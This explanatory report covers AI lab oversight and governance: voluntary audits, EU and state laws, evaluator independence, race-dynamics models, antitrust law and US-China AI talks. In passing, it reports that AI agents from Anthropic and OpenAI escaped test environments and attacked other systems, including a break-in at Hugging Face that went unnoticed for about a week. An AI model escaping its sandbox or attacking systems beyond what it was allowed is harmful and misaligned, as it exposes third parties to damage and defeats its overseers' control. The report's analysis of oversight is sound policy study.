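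In early December, the companies agreed to a set of deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

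All of this is voluntary, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The standards due in January are internal, so an auditor might check a company only against rules that the company wrote.

The European Union has more power over the companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

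The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after agents from both companies escaped from test environments and attacked other systems. But The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, the Commission could inspect the models that a company sells in Europe but might have no power over a prototype that builds their successors.

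California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, deals with internal use more directly. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The law does not require an outside audit.

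| Arrangement | Main requirements | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Access for chosen assessors | October and November 2026 | None; voluntary |
| White House Accord | Internal safety team, outside auditor, internal standards | Deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None; voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Cooperation with the Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models | Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; loss of market access |
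| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents and internal risks | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws requires a waiting period or limits how much research AI may do. But SB 53 could make a voluntary limit enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into that framework, using a new model for capabilities research on the tenth day could violate state law. A fine of $1 million would be small for a company of its size, though a court case would attract attention. Anthropic could also change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

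Amodei wants federal law to require both audits and embedded evaluators. Companies could then no longer choose whether anyone checks their work. The law would still need rules on who selects and pays the evaluators, which records they may see, and what happens when they find a breach.

### Too few qualified auditors

The White House Accord requires six companies to find an auditor by the end of the year, and few organisations can do the work. METR has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, and it already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the people best able to judge a frontier training run work for the companies that need auditing, which can pay far more than a nonprofit. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reported in November that independent AI auditors had trouble recruiting.

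METR's study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people this kind of checking needs. Bot Mutiny says the study took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. Repeating it every three months at all six companies would take about 13 full-time people. That is feasible, but the study covers only how much AI speeds up research. Other teams would have to examine security, biological risks, misalignment and whether companies keep to a waiting period.

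Continuous checking would take far more work than a quarterly study. Embedded evaluators will probably have to leave much of the reading of company records to AI agents, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. If they use the company's model for this, they depend on the system they are supposed to check. They could reduce this risk by reading a random sample themselves and using another developer's model, but then the company would have to give a rival's model access to its secrets.

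### Consent and independence

Gyges (2026) answers *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. Gyges considers METR far too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A bank, by contrast, cannot expel its supervisors for criticizing it. Gyges thinks METR's staff know they could lose their access if they "don't play nice".

METR's earlier work shows how consent can shape an assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR needed good relations with the companies to do the study, and it let them leave without any public announcement. This may have helped persuade four rivals to take part, but if companies can leave quietly, the public may hear only about those that expect a tolerable result.

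Gyges also objects to METR's ties to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR gets free use of models, which is worth money even if METR never resells it. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Rules for financial auditors would forbid many such connections.

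METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose the conflicts it cannot remove. Its published work has also criticised Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and public wording, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it simply protects the company. The ties could still affect which questions METR asks or how hard it pushes for a document, and such effects would be much harder for readers to notice than a favourable conclusion. It would help to use several evaluators with different funders and to have someone other than the company choose them.

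*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes an independent outside panel that would report to a government body and could bypass a company's board. The paper also proposes requiring a human to approve the creation or promotion of every successor model.

### Reliance on whistleblowers

A handful of evaluators cannot attend every meeting, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look. Employees may notice a forbidden experiment months before it appears in any record an evaluator thinks to open. They also take a much greater personal risk than evaluators do by reporting it. They could lose their jobs and possibly shares worth a lot of money, and a report that makes their employer's shares fall could hurt their colleagues too.

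SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its strongest protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. It may not cover researchers who train models, though they are more likely to see a waiting period broken. The Paris Declaration promises confidential channels for whistleblowers but includes no penalties.

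Automation also reduces the number of people who could report a violation. If 50 people know about a violation and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to about 10%. Interviews also become less useful, because staff cannot describe experiments they never followed. Requiring named employees to understand and approve each major change to a model's training would keep at least a few people in a position to notice a violation.

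## Getting rival companies and countries to agree

Evaluators and inspectors can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but few companies will make that promise while their rivals race. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why developers who all want to slow down might still fail to do so.

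### A dilemma or a problem of trust

Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. The table gives one developer's payoff in three versions of this game, using illustrative numbers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) supplies the first two versions and applies them to states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the best people at every kind of thinking).

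| Game | Both slow | It races, rival slows | Both race | It slows, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival slows down, a developer gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Each developer therefore races whatever the other does, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. In the assurance game, a developer that races alone gets only 2, perhaps because the winner would also suffer if its AI escaped control. Each developer then prefers to slow down if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races.

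An assurance game requires more trust when being left behind is worse. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so slowing is better once p is above 50%. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −3 instead of 0, p has to be above 80%. Governments that fear such a disaster would need to be very sure that their rivals will slow down too.

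Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing overestimate its payoffs. They say racing raises the risk of losing control of AI and of a preventive war, and that the winner might not stay far ahead because rivals could steal its model weights, train on its outputs or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their revised payoffs, racing is better than slowing if the rival races and no worse if the rival slows, so a cautious government would still race. Trust could solve the problem only if the payoff from racing alone fell below 3, the payoff when both sides slow.

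Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the AI companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That sounds more like an assurance game, since in a true prisoner's dilemma a company would still race even if it were sure its rival would slow down. The difference matters because companies in an assurance game mainly need reliable information about each other, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties.

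### How dangerous racing has to be

Rival companies' incentives to stop depend partly on the danger. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that develop a technology until they stop for good, where a disaster would end the profits of both. If the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, each company continues whatever the other does, but if it is large, each wants to stop only if the other stops too.

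*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which the companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

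In the simplest case, the yearly rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever technology is ahead of safety. Two companies that start level with safety research then both do better by pacing if:

λ > (1 − g) · m

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed, and m is how fast their profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, the threshold is 5% a year. Two companies could then profit from racing at a 4% yearly risk of disaster, which almost anyone else would find outrageous. The companies in this model count only their own lost profits, so even an agreement that worked perfectly between them could expose everyone else to far too much risk.

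People may also race when the payoffs don't justify it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Their choices depended on their early moves, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as their attitude to risk. This suggests that reducing the fear of losing might help as much as publicising the danger, though a laboratory game cannot show how a chief executive or president would act.

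### Why information can make a race worse

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has an awkward implication for transparency. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

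If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. The chance is zero if µ is at least en. Disaster is more likely with more teams or more enmity, and less likely when skill matters more. The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 1.

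| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In all three cases, it is safest for competitors not to know how far along their rivals are. A leader who can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut back on safety than one who doesn't know where its rivals stand. This seems to count against embedded evaluators and public capability scores.

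Fudenberg and Koh object that the race in this model happens all at once, so nobody can watch a rival and respond. In their July model, companies can stop safely because each sees when the other has stopped. If that news arrives too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. In their September model, pacing is also harder when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, since a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

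Both results can be right. Knowing that a rival is close encourages a company to race if racing is its only option, but lets it slow down safely if the two have an agreement. An evaluator could get some of the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by telling rivals whether a company has kept to its limit, but not how close it is to overtaking them.

Faster detection can also backfire if the companies trust each other only moderately. In the July model, each may wait for proof that the other has stopped, since it loses little by waiting when that proof would arrive quickly. A common starting date, with an evaluator confirming that both had begun, would make this less likely.

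### When secret racing stops paying

Let G be what a developer gains by racing in secret, P what it loses if others catch it, and d the chance that they catch it in time. Both amounts are relative to keeping the agreement. On average, cheating is worth:

(1 − d) · G − d · P

Cheating stops being worthwhile when d is above G/(G + P). In the prisoner's dilemma above, a side that races in secret gets 4 instead of 3, so G is 1. If the rival responds by racing too, the cheater gets 2 instead of 3, so P is also 1. A system that catches more than half of all cheating in time would therefore make keeping the agreement the better choice, as long as the other side keeps it too.

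This assumes that a developer loses the whole gain when caught. An AI developer might keep much of the gain, because its researchers would still know what they had discovered. If it keeps half of G, the threshold rises to G/(G/2 + P).

| Gain G | Penalty P | Detection needed if the cheater loses the gain | Detection needed if it keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 22% |
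| 3 | 1 | 75% | Even certain detection is not enough |

Large penalties can make up for weak inspections. If monthly inspections have a 19% chance of catching a breach of a 60-day waiting period, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain from the breach to deter it. California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking a published safety framework would then deter only violations worth less than about $235,000. Public anger and lost customers might cost a company far more than the fine, but the company could not know that in advance.

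Countries face a further difficulty because punishing a cheater also hurts the country that imposes the punishment. If the only possible response is to restart the race, a government may prefer to ignore doubtful evidence of cheating. A threat of increasingly severe steps, like those Baker and colleagues suggest, would be more credible.

### The obstacle of competition law

Companies that want to slow down together also have to comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, because rivals who limit output usually do so to raise prices. A company can be criminally fined up to $100 million, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for price-fixing and similar cartels, but a promise between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay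 their next models would still limit what customers can buy.

Concern for safety is a weak defence under competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court would not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Agreements about technology can also break competition law. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the rules required. An AI slowdown would have a much better purpose, but it would also involve rivals agreeing on how far to develop a technology.

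Even an offer carries some risk, because the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that invited a rival to collude. A company can safely delay its own model for its own reasons, as Anthropic did in November. It can also lobby for a law alongside its competitors.

Government support could take several forms:

- The Justice Department could write that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. States and private parties could still sue.
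- The government could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.
- Congress could pass an exemption for specified safety measures.
- Congress could impose the same limit on every frontier company, which would make an agreement between them unnecessary.

Informal encouragement from the White House would not be enough to protect cooperating companies from competition law. In 1940, the Supreme Court refused to let oil companies excuse price-fixing by arguing that officials had known and approved of it. A law that applies to everyone is the best of these options because it also binds companies that would never volunteer. An exemption from competition law would be quicker, but it could help the largest companies protect their profits, which that law is meant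 to prevent. An exemption should therefore cover things like waiting periods and shared security measures, exclude prices and customers, and expire unless Congress renews it.

So far, the companies have coordinated on information and testing but have not announced a common limit on the speed of AI development. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The White House accord and the Paris Declaration added shared promises about auditors, reporting and shutdown mechanisms. Martin notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed with Amodei within 24 hours of his September essay. AI stocks fell that week, evidently because investors thought a slowdown might happen and would be expensive. That expense helps explain why it is harder for companies to sign a contract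 than to agree with the essay.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They got further during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

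The White House published the same two AI measures in its own fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list, however, calls it AI throughout. Berkowitz also notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs from the summit overall, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

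The incident channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done. The channel will work only if companies quickly notice such incidents and report them to their governments.

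The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but put much less in writing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

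A day later, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both governments keep to it, the agreement would not affect how companies use AI to build better AI.

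Export controls remain a source of conflict. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. In September, Stan reported that even chips with an American export licence were not reaching China. The controls make it harder for China to overtake the United States during a slowdown, so they may make Americans more willing to accept one. But they also give China reason to suspect that a slowdown is another way to keep it behind. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, though it could not easily take back chips already sold if the agreement failed.

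### Who could break out

An agreement is fragile if one party could leave or cheat and get ahead before the others can respond. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks in early December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies keep internal.

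China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, Colossus 2. A training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. China could combine several sites, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

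Followers can learn from the leader's products and train on their outputs, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Once they reach the frontier, they have nobody left to copy and need more compute of their own, so a three-month gap does not mean that China could take the lead three months after an American pause. However, any group with enough chips can build on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

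In the pacing strategy from Fudenberg and Koh's September model, the company that is behind keeps racing, while the leader pauses once it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits for that research or its rival to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China. American proposals, however, mostly aim for a slowdown that preserves the American lead. China would be giving up its chance to catch up, so it would probably want something in return, such as chips, access to the best models or a say in when development resumes.

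### Four possible institutions

| Institution | Founding members | Main powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body linked to the UN | Potentially every UN member | Set standards, support verification, call meetings | The United States and China could ignore it |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | States that accept inspections | Inspect sites and report violations | Needs reliable inspection tools and a reason for states to join |
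| Club of democracies | The United States and its allies | Set common rules, control most of the chip supply | Leaves out China |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | The United States and China, then others | Cap training, track chips, restrict research, punish violators | Requires political support that does not exist |

The leaders' statement that Finland's president published in September asks UN members to explore the first of these. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 AI experts in 2025, but the panel can only assess evidence. A UN body would give smaller countries a voice in decisions that affect them. Enforcement would be much harder, since the United States and China can each veto Security Council action.

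An agency like the IAEA could inspect chips and data centres more independently than either rival could. Under the nuclear bargain, states that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections got help with civilian nuclear power. An AI agency could offer access to advanced models or chips on similar terms. But it would also have to inspect the leading powers, whereas the nuclear bargain let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. That bargain also took 17 years to put in place. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, it opened in 1957, and the treaty that requires most states to accept its inspections took effect in 1970. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

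A club of democracies could act sooner because the strongest AI companies and most of the firms that make advanced chips would be based in its member countries. It could agree on waiting periods or inspections and deny chips to countries that refused these terms. Without China, though, members could slow down only as much as their lead over it allowed, and Chinese leaders might see the club as an alliance against them. The club makes more sense as a place to test inspections that the United States and China could both accept later.

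### The draft treaty and its critics

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, go furthest. Their draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until it is safe, which could take decades. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and unmonitored groups of chips at 16 H100s. It would also prohibit research on better general-purpose AI, since developers could use better methods to get around the caps. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and governments would interview the people able to do the banned research. Companies could still run existing models and develop specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

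An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The coalition would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside it. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the project.

That last step could be extremely dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a related proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. They warn that as data centres become harder to sabotage, missiles might be the only option left, and a government could attack the wrong site by mistake. They still think deterrence deserves study, because an unrestrained race could also lead to war. A treaty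 with inspectors would give governments better evidence before they had to decide whether to attack.

A broad agreement is better because countries outside it could catch up with those that pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect most countries to join if both powers lead, either to gain security and access to AI or to avoid sanctions. This is plausible for countries that depend on American or Chinese chips, but less so for a country that already has enough chips for a secret project.

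Negotiations could easily take longer than the six months or couple of years these partial pauses would gain. To start sooner, Scher and colleagues propose stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions as political support grows. The September agreements could become a first stage if the two governments defined an incident and practised reporting one. But the draft's strongest protections would come last, and AI research may already be accelerating.

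The draft would also concentrate power in the two governments that control the council. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian state, but they argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. The argument is strong if superintelligence is only a few years away. If it is much further off or impossible, countries would have accepted surveillance and limits on science to prevent something that was not imminent. Regular votes on renewal and a council with more members would reduce these risks but slow decisions.

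Finally, a long halt would delay any benefits that better general-purpose models could bring to medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues accept this delay because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving the relevant problems over several years. But if some of those problems appear only in more capable models, researchers could not build that record without training the models the treaty forbids. The draft suggests a single, globally monitored project as one way to resume development. This would let researchers study stronger models but leave only one place in the world to build them.
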